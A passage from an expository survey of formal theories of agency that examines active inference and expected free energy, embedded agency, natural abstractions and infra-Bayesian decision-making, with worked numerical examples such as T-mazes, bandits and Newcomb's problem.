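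Models often turn these scores into probabilities by making each action's probability proportional to 2 to the power −*G*. Under that rule, the rat would visit the cue first only 40% of the time and each arm 30%. Modellers can make the rat favour the best-scoring action more strongly by multiplying the scores by a constant greater than 1, or have it always take the most likely action.

van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2021), in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, write the formula in another way, as the negative of the information gained minus the expected log preference. Adding the two is possible because both are in bits, but it makes the choice sensitive to how strongly the modeller states the preferences. If a shock were only one bit less desirable than a signal, an arm would be half a bit better than the cue on average. That outweighs the 0.436 bits of extra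 information, so the rat would gamble.

A rat that skipped the cue would be making a mistake. A planner that maximized expected log preference over both moves would visit the cue first, even if it placed no value on information for its own sake, because the signal makes cheese more likely on the second move. In this maze, valuing information for its own sake partly makes up for the rat's failure to look two moves ahead.

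### Deriving agency from physics

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) tried to show that behaviour of this kind follows from physical assumptions. They divide the world into external states *s*, observable states *o* (such as those of the eyes and skin), and autonomous states *a* (such as those of the muscles), which the agent controls. All three change over time according to some probability distribution *P*. The main assumption is that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed history of the external states determines what it observes and does. They justify this by noting that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics.

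Let *h* be the agent's history so far, and let *a*, *s* and *o* now stand for whole paths into the future. The definition of conditional probability gives

$$-\log P(a\mid h)=\log P(s,o\mid a,h)-\log P(s,o,a\mid h)$$

Each term on the right splits in two. One part of the first is the probability of the observations given the external path and the actions, and one part of the second is the probability of the actions given the external path and the observations. For a precise agent both probabilities are 1, so their logarithms are zero. Averaging what remains over the paths that might follow the action gives

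$$-\log P(a\mid h)=E_{P(s,o\mid a,h)}\bigl[\log P(s\mid a,h)-\log P(s,o\mid h)\bigr]$$

If *P*(*s*, *o* | *a*, *h*) represents the agent's predictions and *P*(*s*, *o* | *h*) represents its preferences, the right-hand side has the form of an expected free energy. The agent is then more likely to take actions with lower expected free energy.

The algebra is correct, but calling *P*(*s*, *o* | *h*) "preferences" adds something that is not in it. The term is just the probability of what will happen, averaged over everything the system might do. A ball might roll into the left branch of a forked pipe eight times in ten. If its path counts as its action, going left has an expected free energy of 0.32 bits and going right 2.32, which are the negative logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2. Da Costa and colleagues exclude such cases by defining autonomous states as the ones an agent has agency over, which assumes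 the distinction between agents and other things instead of deriving it.

The precision assumption also implies that ambiguity is zero, because if the external path fixes the observations, they are not uncertain given that path. Ambiguity can be positive only in a model too coarse to fix the observations, and the derivation does not hold exactly for such a model. Da Costa and colleagues note that agents' own representations are usually coarse-grained, but they set those representations aside.

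Da Costa and colleagues also argue that active inference makes agents cautious. In their T-maze, each move spent in one arm earns 1,000 dollars, each move in the other loses 1,000, and the agent can leave either arm. Going to the cue first earns 1,000 for certain, while trying an arm first earns 2,000 or nothing, with equal chances. Their agent goes to the cue first, while an agent that maximizes expected reward has no reason to prefer that route. But if log preferences are proportional to dollars, the two routes have the same expected free energy, so the formula alone does not produce the caution. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a reward maximizer would be as cautious if the loss counted as 1,001 dollars and staying at the junction cost one.

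### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston and colleagues set a more demanding standard, based on what the world model contains. Reactive behaviour, such as a thermostat's, responds to the present input without predicting the consequences of actions. In sentient behaviour, the system chooses actions by their predicted effects on what it will sense. ("Sentient" here does not imply feeling.) In intentional behaviour, the system also aims at a particular hidden state, possibly many steps away. They suggest that insects may be sentient in this sense and that mammals may be intentional.

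To reach a distant goal, their intentional agent plans backward:

1. It marks the goal state.
2. It marks every state from which one move could lead to a marked state.
3. It repeats this until it has marked its present state.
4. It then adds a large penalty to any next move that would take it off the path to the goal, and chooses among the remaining moves by expected free energy.

The calculation is quick because it uses a threshold to sort transition probabilities into two groups, possible and impossible. If a move that succeeds one time in ten is above the threshold, the agent treats it like one that always succeeds. The calculation therefore works best where the agent knows exactly what its actions do.

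The motivation for Friston and colleagues' simulation was an experiment in which neurons grown in a dish controlled the paddle in a game of Pong. When the neurons missed the ball, the experimenters either stimulated them with unpredictable noise or stopped stimulating them. Short rallies developed within minutes. Friston and colleagues simulated the noise version with an agent that saw 30 pixels and did not initially know how they related to its 40 hidden states. The agent had no preference for hitting the ball. As it learned that misses led to noise, it began to avoid them because they were ambiguous, and it managed rallies of up to seven hits. On a wider, lower court, its rallies reached at most four hits. Once the researchers made hitting the ball its intended state, the agent played the harder game fluently within three simulated minutes.

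They also gave two agents 100 problems based on the Tower of Hanoi, with four balls on three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Both agents looked one move ahead. The agent that also used backward planning solved all 100 problems, while the other solved only problems that needed four moves or fewer.

These results show that backward planning is useful, which computer scientists had long known from dynamic programming. They give weaker support to the claim that reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) can't explain such behaviour, because the simulations compared active inference agents only with one another. The results also don't show that the neurons lacked intentions. Friston and colleagues infer this because the neurons in the dish didn't sustain fluent play, but a culture could fail to play well for many other reasons.

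This account of intention also covers only part of Bratman's account. An agent with a fixed goal can rule out some moves without weighing them, much as an agent with an intention does, but the algorithm does not determine when the agent should reconsider its goal. Friston and colleagues add that a baby could not act intentionally by their definition, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states.

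### Measuring agency by empowerment

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose assessing agency in artificial systems by whether their actions are intentional (based on beliefs and desires), rational (following from the system's world model) and explainable (traceable to its internal states). They argue that an active inference agent meets all three criteria because an observer can inspect its beliefs, its preferences and the score it gives each action. The rationality criterion is hard to fail, however, because they attribute any odd behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a wrong model.

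To measure degrees of agency, they use empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it observes next:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;O)$$

In Wilson and colleagues' T-maze, the cue is always accurate, the good arm always gives cheese, and the agent looks one step ahead. At the start, each arm is equally likely to lead to cheese or a shock. Going left and going right therefore count as one action, visiting the cue counts as another, and empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the agent enters an arm, it will see the same thing whatever it does next, so empowerment falls to zero. If it visits the cue, it can then choose among cheese, a shock and another signal, so empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues label zero bits low agency, 1 bit intermediate agency and 1.585 bits high agency.

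But the agent has the same beliefs about how the maze works, the same preferences and the same way of choosing throughout. The measure tracks how much control the agent's situation gives it, so a person tied to a chair would also score low. Wilson and colleagues calculated what the agent could do if it were free to pick any action. They point out that if preferences count as constraints, an agent that always wants the cheese has zero empowerment throughout, because it only ever takes one action.

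The result also depends on how coarsely the modeller describes the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent observes its position as well as cheese or shocks. Left and right then look different from the start, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only observations that the agent has preferences about. That removes the problem in this maze, but an assessor would first have to know the agent's preferences. So far they have tried the measure only on this hand-built model.

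### How this differs from a price on information

Genewein and colleagues' bounded-rationality account also uses a free energy. Their agent maximizes *E*[*U*] − λ*D*(*p* ‖ *p*₀), which is expected utility minus a penalty for departing from its habit *p*₀. In active inference, the agent minimizes *D*(*q* ‖ φ), where the reference function φ combines its world model with its preferences and need not add up to one. Setting φ(*a*) = *p*₀(*a*) 2^(*U*(*a*)/λ) translates one formula into the other, and both then give the same probabilities for actions.

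Gottwald and Braun argue that the two theories remain different. The first includes λ because processing capacity is limited. The second, active inference, starts from the problem of inference and uses free energy to measure how badly a belief fits a reference function. Other error measures with the same minimum would work as well. Resource limits enter active inference mainly through the approximations that make inference manageable. In Gottwald and Braun's simulations, some of these approximations, such as treating successive hidden states as independent, are too crude for even simple navigation tasks.

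The theories can also recommend different actions. Suppose a customer's preferences are 0.8 for tea and 0.2 for coffee. One machine always gives tea, and another gives tea with probability 0.8 and coffee with probability 0.2. The second machine might choose at random for each cup, or someone might have filled it in advance with only tea or only coffee.

| | Always tea | Random for each cup | Filled in advance |
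|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log preference | −0.322 | −0.722 | −0.722 |
| Risk | 0.322 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.322 | 0.722 | 0 |

If she treats her log preferences as utilities, she favours the tea machine in both cases. If she minimizes expected free energy, she picks the mixed machine when someone filled it in advance, because its outcomes match her preferences exactly and pressing the button tells her what is inside. She does so even if she will never use the machine again. Her modeller could avoid this result by raising her preference for tea to 0.999. But then the numbers would no longer represent how often she would like each drink, and Gottwald and Braun ask whether to write preferences as a distribution at all.

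They also dispute the claim that perception and action minimize a single quantity. In the most common version of active inference, the reference function contains the expected free energy, which depends on the agent's current beliefs, so the target moves as the agent adjusts its beliefs toward it. Modellers usually avoid this by optimizing beliefs about states separately from choosing actions, but that amounts to using two free energies. Van de Laar and colleagues also note that expected free energy does not have the form of a variational free energy.

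In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) reply by adding "epistemic priors" to the world model, which favour actions that keep options open and states that produce informative observations. Minimizing one variational free energy then minimizes the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a complexity term for changing beliefs. This does give the agent a single quantity to minimize, but they define the added priors in terms of the beliefs the agent is optimizing, so that quantity still changes as the beliefs change. They also chose the priors to obtain this result, and anyone who doubts that agents should minimize expected free energy can equally doubt the priors.

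### Why not stay in a dark room?

If organisms minimize surprise, they should apparently seek the most predictable surroundings. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who objects that the best way to do this would be to sit in a dark room and never come out.

The usual reply to the dark-room problem, which also appears in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that surprise is relative to an agent's model. Evolution and experience have given people a model in which they are fed, watered and active, so a long stay in the dark would greatly surprise them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to be in the dark. In the formula for expected free energy, a room that is certain to be dark has no ambiguity, and its risk is −log₂ *P̃*(dark).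 The risk is 6.6 bits for a person who gives darkness a preference of 0.01 and 0.15 bits for a bat that gives it 0.9.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the principle alone does not predict where any animal will go. Those predictions depend entirely on the numbers assigned to the animal's preferences. The value of information gives an agent another reason to leave, but only if it expects to learn something outside. The simulated Pong player shows how much depends on such details, since it would have had little reason to play if every miss had led to predictable silence instead of noise.

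Some defenders say instead that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about what is outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects this because, by the same reasoning, an agent that seeks dark rooms would be optimistic too.

### Can a belief do the work of a desire?

*Cultivating creativity* describes predictive processing as explaining behaviour entirely through probabilistic beliefs. On this view, a thirsty man reaches for water because he predicts that he will drink. But people usually revise beliefs that turn out to be false, whereas a man with no water in the house still wants some. Critics say the theory leaves a "desert landscape" without desires.

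Wilson and colleagues reply that active inference represents the agent's beliefs about the present and its preferences over observations as separate distributions, so the agent can represent an empty glass while preferring a full one. This seems true of the models, including the T-maze above. But "prior belief" is then a misleading name for the preference distribution, since the agent does not correct it when it observes an empty glass. The theory then has something very like utilities, which weakens its claim to explain behaviour with fewer basic ingredients than its rivals.

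### Markov blankets around rocks

The free energy principle applies to any system with a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the system's inside from its outside. The separation means that once the blanket's states are known, the outside gives no further information about the inside. For an animal, the blanket consists of its senses and the parts that act on its surroundings. According to Friston and colleagues, the internal states of such a system will look as if they track what is outside.

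A rock seems to have a Markov blanket, because its surface separates its interior from the weather. Its core temperature also follows the average temperature outside. If having a Markov blanket were enough for agency, the rock would be an agent, and its core temperature would count as a belief about the climate.

Defenders can accept that the principle covers rocks. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* presents it as applying to everything from a thermostat or a virus to human civilizations. Under the distinction drawn by Friston and colleagues, a rock still does not behave sentiently, because it has no model of what its actions would lead to. This is a good answer, but it means that what distinguishes agents is predicting the consequences of their possible actions, not having a blanket. Craik had already described this kind of prediction in 1943 without appealing to free energy.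 The mathematics is also disputed. Gottwald and Braun report that Biehl and colleagues challenged surprise minimization as a general principle in 2020, and that Friston and colleagues responded.

### In the brain or in the description?

The distinction between "process" and "as if" interpretations matters here too. A brain could behave as if it minimized free energy without containing the probabilities in the formulas. Friston and colleagues often use "as if" wording, and the derivation by Da Costa and colleagues does not describe what is inside an agent's head.

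Other researchers want the theory to describe a mechanism. They interpret the steps of the calculation as messages that neurons pass to one another, some carrying predictions and others errors. Gottwald and Braun point out that such schemes existed before anyone linked them to free energy. They consider it an open question whether active inference makes any specific prediction that earlier models can't explain.

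Friston and colleagues cite work in which the free energy account quantitatively predicted changes in the activity and connections of cultured neurons. This is some evidence that the formulas describe how the neurons change. It does not show that a culture contains anything like the 40 hidden states that the researchers chose for the simulated Pong player. This may not matter to someone who regards agency as a stance that an observer takes.

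It matters more to the claim that a brain plans with a hierarchy of coarse and fine predictions. To establish that claim for the man with the cup, researchers would have to find brain activity that represents the slow prediction of drinking and show that altering that activity changes his reach.

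## Agents that are part of the world they model

The courier's world model contained a bridge, a ring road and the weather but not the courier, and the rat's model contained its position in the maze but not its brain. Leaving these out does no harm in small problems, but an agent is a physical thing, and its thinking happens inside the world it is thinking about. An agent that is a physical part of the environment it models is called an embedded agent.

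### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two imaginary players. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller and sees only through the screen. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, try out inputs in his head and pick the best. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than her environment and made of the same kind of stuff, and the action she takes is itself a fact about that environment.

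Most theories of rational choice suit an agent that is outside the world it models. The clearest case is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, which assigns a probability to every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. Savage's theory also separates the agent from the world, because his acts only make sense if the state of the world leaves open which act the person will choose.

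Emmy's model of the world has to fit inside Emmy, who is part of that world. Suppose her memory holds 10 bits and the rest of the world holds another 10. The world then has 2²⁰ possible states and her memory has 2¹⁰, so each state of her memory must stand for 1,024 states of the world on average. If her memory held a thousand bits, the figure would still be 1,024, because her memory is part of the world she is modelling. A fully detailed model of herself would have to be as big as she is.

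This argument rules out a detailed picture of the world, but not a short description of it. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting state of the universe and still be unable to work out most of the consequences. They call this uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. A short description therefore doesn't help Emmy much, because she needs to know the consequences to plan.

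### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. As observations come in, it shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predicted them well. Many of the guarantees for this method assume realizability, which means the true environment is one of the hypotheses, with a prior above zero. Emmy can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis, so the assumption fails for her.

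One guarantee survives. If hypothesis *h* has prior probability *w*, the agent gives any sequence of observations *x* at least *w* times the probability that *h* gives it, so

$$-\log_2 P(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 P_h(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

With *w* = 1/8, the agent's predictions are at most 3 bits worse than those of *h* over the whole sequence, however long it is. Emmy will therefore predict almost as well as her best hypothesis, which may itself predict poorly.

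For example, suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 flips, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails is common, and it puts the odds at about 58 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis, so the agent is 98% sure of something false. If it keeps watching, the surplus will eventually reverse and the agent will become just as sure of the other hypothesis, and it will keep switching between them forever. Throughout, it expects to win nearly 60% of its bets but wins only half.

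Demski and Garrabrant add that, without realizability, estimates of an average can be arbitrarily bad and the agent may misidentify hidden causes. Existing proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, assume realizability.

An embedded agent has a related difficulty in using the bounds that Abel and colleagues proved for merged states. The bounds compare a coarse model with a detailed one, and the agent has no detailed model of its whole world. A designer with a better model could check Emmy's coarse model, but she can't check it herself.

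### An agent that knows what it will do

A model of the world that includes the agent also includes the agent's decision. Demski and Garrabrant show why this is awkward with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent wants only money, so it should take the ten. Suppose that it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will. To compare the options, it works out the expected utility of taking the five:

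$$E[U\mid A=5]=\sum_u u\,\frac{P(U=u,\,A=5)}{P(A=5)}$$

The agent's model gives taking the five a probability of zero. The agent can't work out what that option is worth, because the calculation divides zero by zero.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse and take the five. Suppose it looks for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the five if it proves that the five brings more than the ten, and otherwise takes the ten. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the five I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing".

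1. Suppose there is a proof of *P*. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The first half of *P* is then true, since the agent gets 5 dollars. The second half is true as well, because in logic an if-then statement with a false "if" part counts as true.
3. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and the agent can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove "a proof of *P* would make *P* true", it can prove *P*.
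5. The agent therefore proves *P* and takes the five.

The reasoning is valid, though it looks circular. The agent's design is peculiar, and nobody expects a real machine to lose five dollars this way. The example matters because people easily take the ten dollars, even when they know in advance that they will, and nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how they do it.

Adding some uncertainty doesn't reliably help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. This agent can calculate the value of going right, but it concludes that going right is terrible because its circuits would then be damaged. Forcing the agent to occasionally try each action at random gives it experience of both paths, but that experience can also mislead it. For example, a security guard who steals once, on a random impulse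 that no interviewer could have foreseen, learns little about what happens to guards who steal as a policy.

People may cope with being part of the world they model by leaving themselves out of the model. Someone choosing between two bills thinks about the bills and treats her own choice as open. If her brain has already determined the choice, treating it as open is a useful idealization. Bratman's planner saves effort by assuming that she will do what she intends, but she assumes this only after deciding.

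A model that leaves out the agent using it stops working when other people are modelling that agent. A traffic map can have the same problem, as Wentworth, an independent researcher, points out in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*. If many drivers follow the map's advice to take a quiet road, the road fills up. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, each of which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers on it. If the map shows the north road as faster, they all take it, and it takes 20 minutes while the south road takes 10. Showing the south road as faster would also make the forecast wrong. But if the map sends each driver north or south at random, about 500 take each road, both roads take about 15 minutes, and a forecast of equal times is correct.

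Demski and Garrabrant describe a general version of this trick, called reflective oracles. These oracles answer questions about agents that reason about one another, and they randomize when a definite answer would contradict itself. Agents that use them need unlimited computing power, so unlike Emmy, they are not computationally smaller than their world.

### Keeping what matters far away

Wentworth claims that most problems of embedded agency reduce to a problem about coarse models: which information can an agent throw away and still make reliable predictions? (He calls this "abstraction", a broader use than the one here, since his summaries may be slightly wrong.) His standard example is a gas. A mole of helium has about 6 × 10²³ atoms, each with a position and a velocity. To predict the pressure on the walls, one needs only the number of atoms *N*, their average energy *Ē* and the volume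 *V*:

$$p=\frac{2N\bar E}{3V}$$

At room temperature, the atoms have a total energy of about 3,740 joules, which gives a pressure of about one atmosphere in a 25-litre container. This description uses three numbers in place of more than 10²⁴.

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth gave a general reason why so few numbers are enough. Influences travel through intermediate things, and each step adds noise. He pictures a region of the world surrounded by nested Markov blankets, like the layers of an onion, so that events inside can affect the outside only through every layer. Information about the center cannot increase on the way out. According to what he calls the telephone theorem, only information that the layers pass on almost perfectly remains at a great distance.

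For example, suppose each layer passes on a yes-or-no fact and gets it wrong 1% of the time. An observer has 0.92 bits of information about the original fact after one layer, 0.72 after five, and only 0.013 after a hundred. Information about an atom's exact position is lost in this way after relatively few collisions, but collisions conserve the total energy of an isolated gas. A planner who cares about distant effects can therefore model the energy and ignore the positions.

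The theorem has limits that matter for planning. It describes what happens as distance grows without bound, but most plans concern intermediate distances, where the noisy fact in the example is still useful. Distance is also measured in layers, which can run in different directions. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of a house with two antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that someone in one beam would need a different summary of the house from someone in the other.

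The approach also depends on what kind of universe the agent lives in. Wentworth contrasts ours with an imaginary one that works like a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing a single bit changes the output beyond recognition. Suppose the courier's bridge were open when the number of people awake in the city was even and closed when it was odd. If he knew about everyone except one person, who was equally likely to be awake or asleep, he could only guess whether the bridge was open. Waking somebody up would open or close it, but he couldn't tell which.

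If an embedded agent cared only about things that no imperfect model could help it predict, all its actions would have the same expected utility, and comparing them would be pointless. Improving its model would not help, because an embedded agent can't have a perfect one. Parts of the real world do behave this way. The weather a year from now is close to this, and people plan for the climate instead.

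Wentworth hopes that a good theory of ordinary coarse maps will also show what a map should aim for when it is part of the world it describes. A commenter on his essay doubted this, because self-reference might change what sort of thing a belief has to be, and a theory built without it could settle on the wrong sort. The doubt seems fair. The gas example has no bearing on the choice between two bills. The telephone theorem concerns what an agent should keep about distant things, and the agent's own decision is not distant from it.

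### Hypotheses that leave things open

In her 2021 interview with AXRP, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a mathematical framework for dealing with the failure of realizability in reinforcement learning. She and Alex Appel had set out the theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for every possible observation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in the rest. In the simpler version that Brittany Gelb presents in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, each hypothesis is a credal set, which is closed and convex. The agent then needs only a hypothesis whose set contains the true environment, rather than one that specifies that environment completely.

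To act, the agent scores each policy π by the worst completion of each hypothesis. If it has several hypotheses *C*ᵢ with prior weights *w*ᵢ, it chooses the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu\in C_i}E_\mu[U\mid\pi]$$

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot-machine arms. The agent knows that arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. It doesn't know how the machine sets these probabilities, which may change at every step. The worst case is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent pulls arm 2.

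A Bayesian who treats every value in each range as equally likely also pulls arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The two methods come apart if arm 1's range widens:

| | Range | Midpoint | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.3 to 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.3 |
| Arm 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian now switches to arm 1. The infra-Bayesian stays with arm 2 even if it sees arm 1 pay out more often, because someone may be controlling the machine to lure it. This is sensible if there is such an opponent, but if nobody controls the machine, the agent misses arm 1's more frequent payouts.

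Planning for the worst case can also require tossing a coin. Suppose the courier knows only that exactly one of two bridges is open. If he always picks the same bridge, the worst case is that it is closed. If he picks north with probability *q* and the north bridge is open with probability *p*, he gets across with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). At worst, this is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, so his best choice is *q* = ½, which guarantees him an even chance. The guarantee holds even if an enemy reads his plan before deciding which bridge to close, as long as the enemy can't predict the coin. Randomizing solved the traffic map's problem in the same way.

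### Learning without changing the plan

Learning is harder to get right when an agent plans for the worst case. Suppose a bag holds three red tokens and six that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a token. If it is yellow, the player wins. Otherwise, the player is told that it isn't yellow and then bets on red or black.

Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins if the token is black or yellow, a 6/9 chance whatever the mix of those two colors. A plan to bet on red might win only 3/9 of the time, if there are no yellow tokens. So the player plans to bet on black. But if she then hears "not yellow" and applies the worst-case rule again, black may have no chance of winning, because there may be no black tokens, whereas red has at least a 3/9 chance. She switches to red, against her plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

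Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by counting what each completion would have earned in the branch that did not occur. If *k* of the tokens are black, the yellow branch was worth (6 − *k*)/9. Adding this amount to both bets makes black worth *k*/9 + (6 − *k*)/9 = 6/9 for every *k*. Red is worth 3/9 + (6 − *k*)/9, which can be as low as 3/9, so the player stays with black. Aryal and colleagues represent each completion as a scaled probability distribution plus an offset that holds these amounts, and they rescale the results after each observation. When every set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

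### Does pessimism pay?

The formula weights each hypothesis, and the agent assumes the worst only about what that hypothesis leaves open. A worst-case planner can therefore still prefer one policy to another, even though a meteor could make every policy worthless. If the meteor has its own hypothesis, under which all policies do equally badly, that hypothesis lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice.

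It can still pay heavily for its pessimism. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary prior probabilities for which arm was better but none for whether the world was risky. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world:

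| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, no better than one with a correct prior, and much worse than a well-informed Bayesian in safe worlds. The experiment tests the effect of a bad prior. It provides little evidence about realizability, because the true world was always among the possibilities the agents considered. The program also handles only problems in which the state doesn't change, so it can't yet plan a route.

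Aryal and colleagues also gave their agent a version of Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds 1 dollar, and a closed box holds 10 if a predictor expects the agent to leave the clear box alone. The agent scores whole policies, including their effect on the prediction. It took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. But the researchers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to discover that something was predicting its choice.

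The main difficulty with the theory is choosing the sets that serve as hypotheses. Widening a set makes it more likely to contain the truth, without which its guarantees may be false, but also weakens those guarantees, and a set that allows everything guarantees the agent nothing. In principle, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be an abstraction in the strict sense, since it leaves out details without replacing them with an average. But an embedded agent still has to find a set small enough to be useful, and it cannot be certain that the set contains the truth.

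### Two bottlenecks

Wentworth and Kosoy focus mostly on what an agent takes in. Ruthenis, a researcher who builds on Wentworth's work, adds that an agent's output is a bottleneck too. In this proposal, an agent has to compress its observations into a world model it can process, and compress the state of the world it wants into the few actions it can take. Perception works backward from effects to their causes. Planning also works backward, from a goal to what would cause it, until it reaches one of those actions.

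For the first bottleneck there is a standard calculation, the information bottleneck method. Let *X* be what the agent observes, *Y* what it wants to predict, and *T* its compressed summary of *X*. The method looks for the summary that minimizes

$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y)$$

where β sets how much a bit of prediction is worth relative to a bit of memory. For the courier, *X* is everything he sees and hears when he sets out, *Y* is whether the bridge is open, and *T* could be "wet" or "dry". Ruthenis conjectures that something similar governs the second bottleneck, with actions in the role of the summary.

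The narrower the second bottleneck, the less information needs to pass through the first. A courier's choice among four routes can carry at most two bits, so he never needs to distinguish more than four kinds of day to make that choice. The simulated animal in Genewein and colleagues' work simplified its perception for the same reason.

Ruthenis offers the idea tentatively, and the symmetry is incomplete. The agent can be right or wrong about the one true cause of an observation, but it usually has to choose among many possible means to a goal. Working backward through every cause would also take an agent at least as big as the universe, so the proposal needs a theory of which causes to skip. Ruthenis turns to Wentworth for that theory.

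### Does the world decide what is worth modelling?

If only a little information survives over long distances, agents that care about distant things might all end up with the same coarse model. On AXRP, Wentworth called this the natural abstraction hypothesis. It has three parts: many kinds of agent will converge on roughly the same summaries, people already use most of them, and the summaries consist of the information that matters at a distance.

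As evidence, he pointed out that babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. The number of ways to sort images into apples and non-apples is astronomically large, so babies must already favour a small number of categories before they hear the word. This shows that people share strong expectations about what is worth naming, but not where those expectations come from. They could come from the world babies share or from being members of the same species.

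Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove something more exact. Suppose Alice and Bob both model two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two well-separated portions of a gas. Each uses some hidden variable to explain why the two parts are related. Alice's variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
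- **Redundancy:** Λ can be worked out from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. Either portion of the gas reveals it, and once the temperature is known, the atoms in one portion give almost no further information about those in the other. If Alice's variable Λ is natural, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of Λ, as long as Bob's variable also satisfies mediation. This is because *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Λ, and Bob's variable accounts for everything they share.

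The converse also holds. Bob could choose *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, and the guarantee holds for both choices only if each part determines Alice's variable. The theorem also allows for small errors. In one example, a coin of unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000, and the same side usually comes up more often in both rounds. The bias then determines, to within 0.12 bits, which side came up more often in the first round.

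This is good support for the claim that the world partly determines which concepts agents form. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same observable things and divide them up in the same way. If Alice has a thermometer and Bob can only smell whether the gas contains perfume, each may find a natural variable, but neither variable can be inferred from the other. The theorem also allows Bob's variable to contain much more information than Alice's. It guarantees that he could translate his concepts into hers, but he might never think in hers. Some pairs of things also have no natural variable.

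An agent's goals also seem to affect which summaries it tracks, but its observations limit the choice by limiting what it can predict. Suppose someone cares only about where one particular atom in a gas will be tomorrow. Knowing the pressure doesn't help her predict that, but Wentworth argues that she has nothing better to track. Collisions will have scrambled the atom's position by then, and no measurement of ordinary precision would let her predict it any better than the pressure, volume and temperature do.

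This answer works for the atom, but it depends on the precision of her instruments. An observer with far better ones could predict the atom for longer and would want a different summary. Wentworth has accepted that the best summary depends on an observer's senses. He expects the differences to shrink as agents become more capable, because they can build instruments such as thermal cameras, and because an agent that may discover new goals has reason to learn summaries that serve many goals.

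Even two observers with identical senses may have good reason to include different things in their models. Rain made the courier's bridge slower to cross, but his errand determined whether that was worth including in his model. The strong claim that the world alone determines the right coarse model is therefore false. A weaker version is plausible, in which the world determines which summaries predict well for an observer with given senses, and the observer's goals and resources determine which of those to keep.

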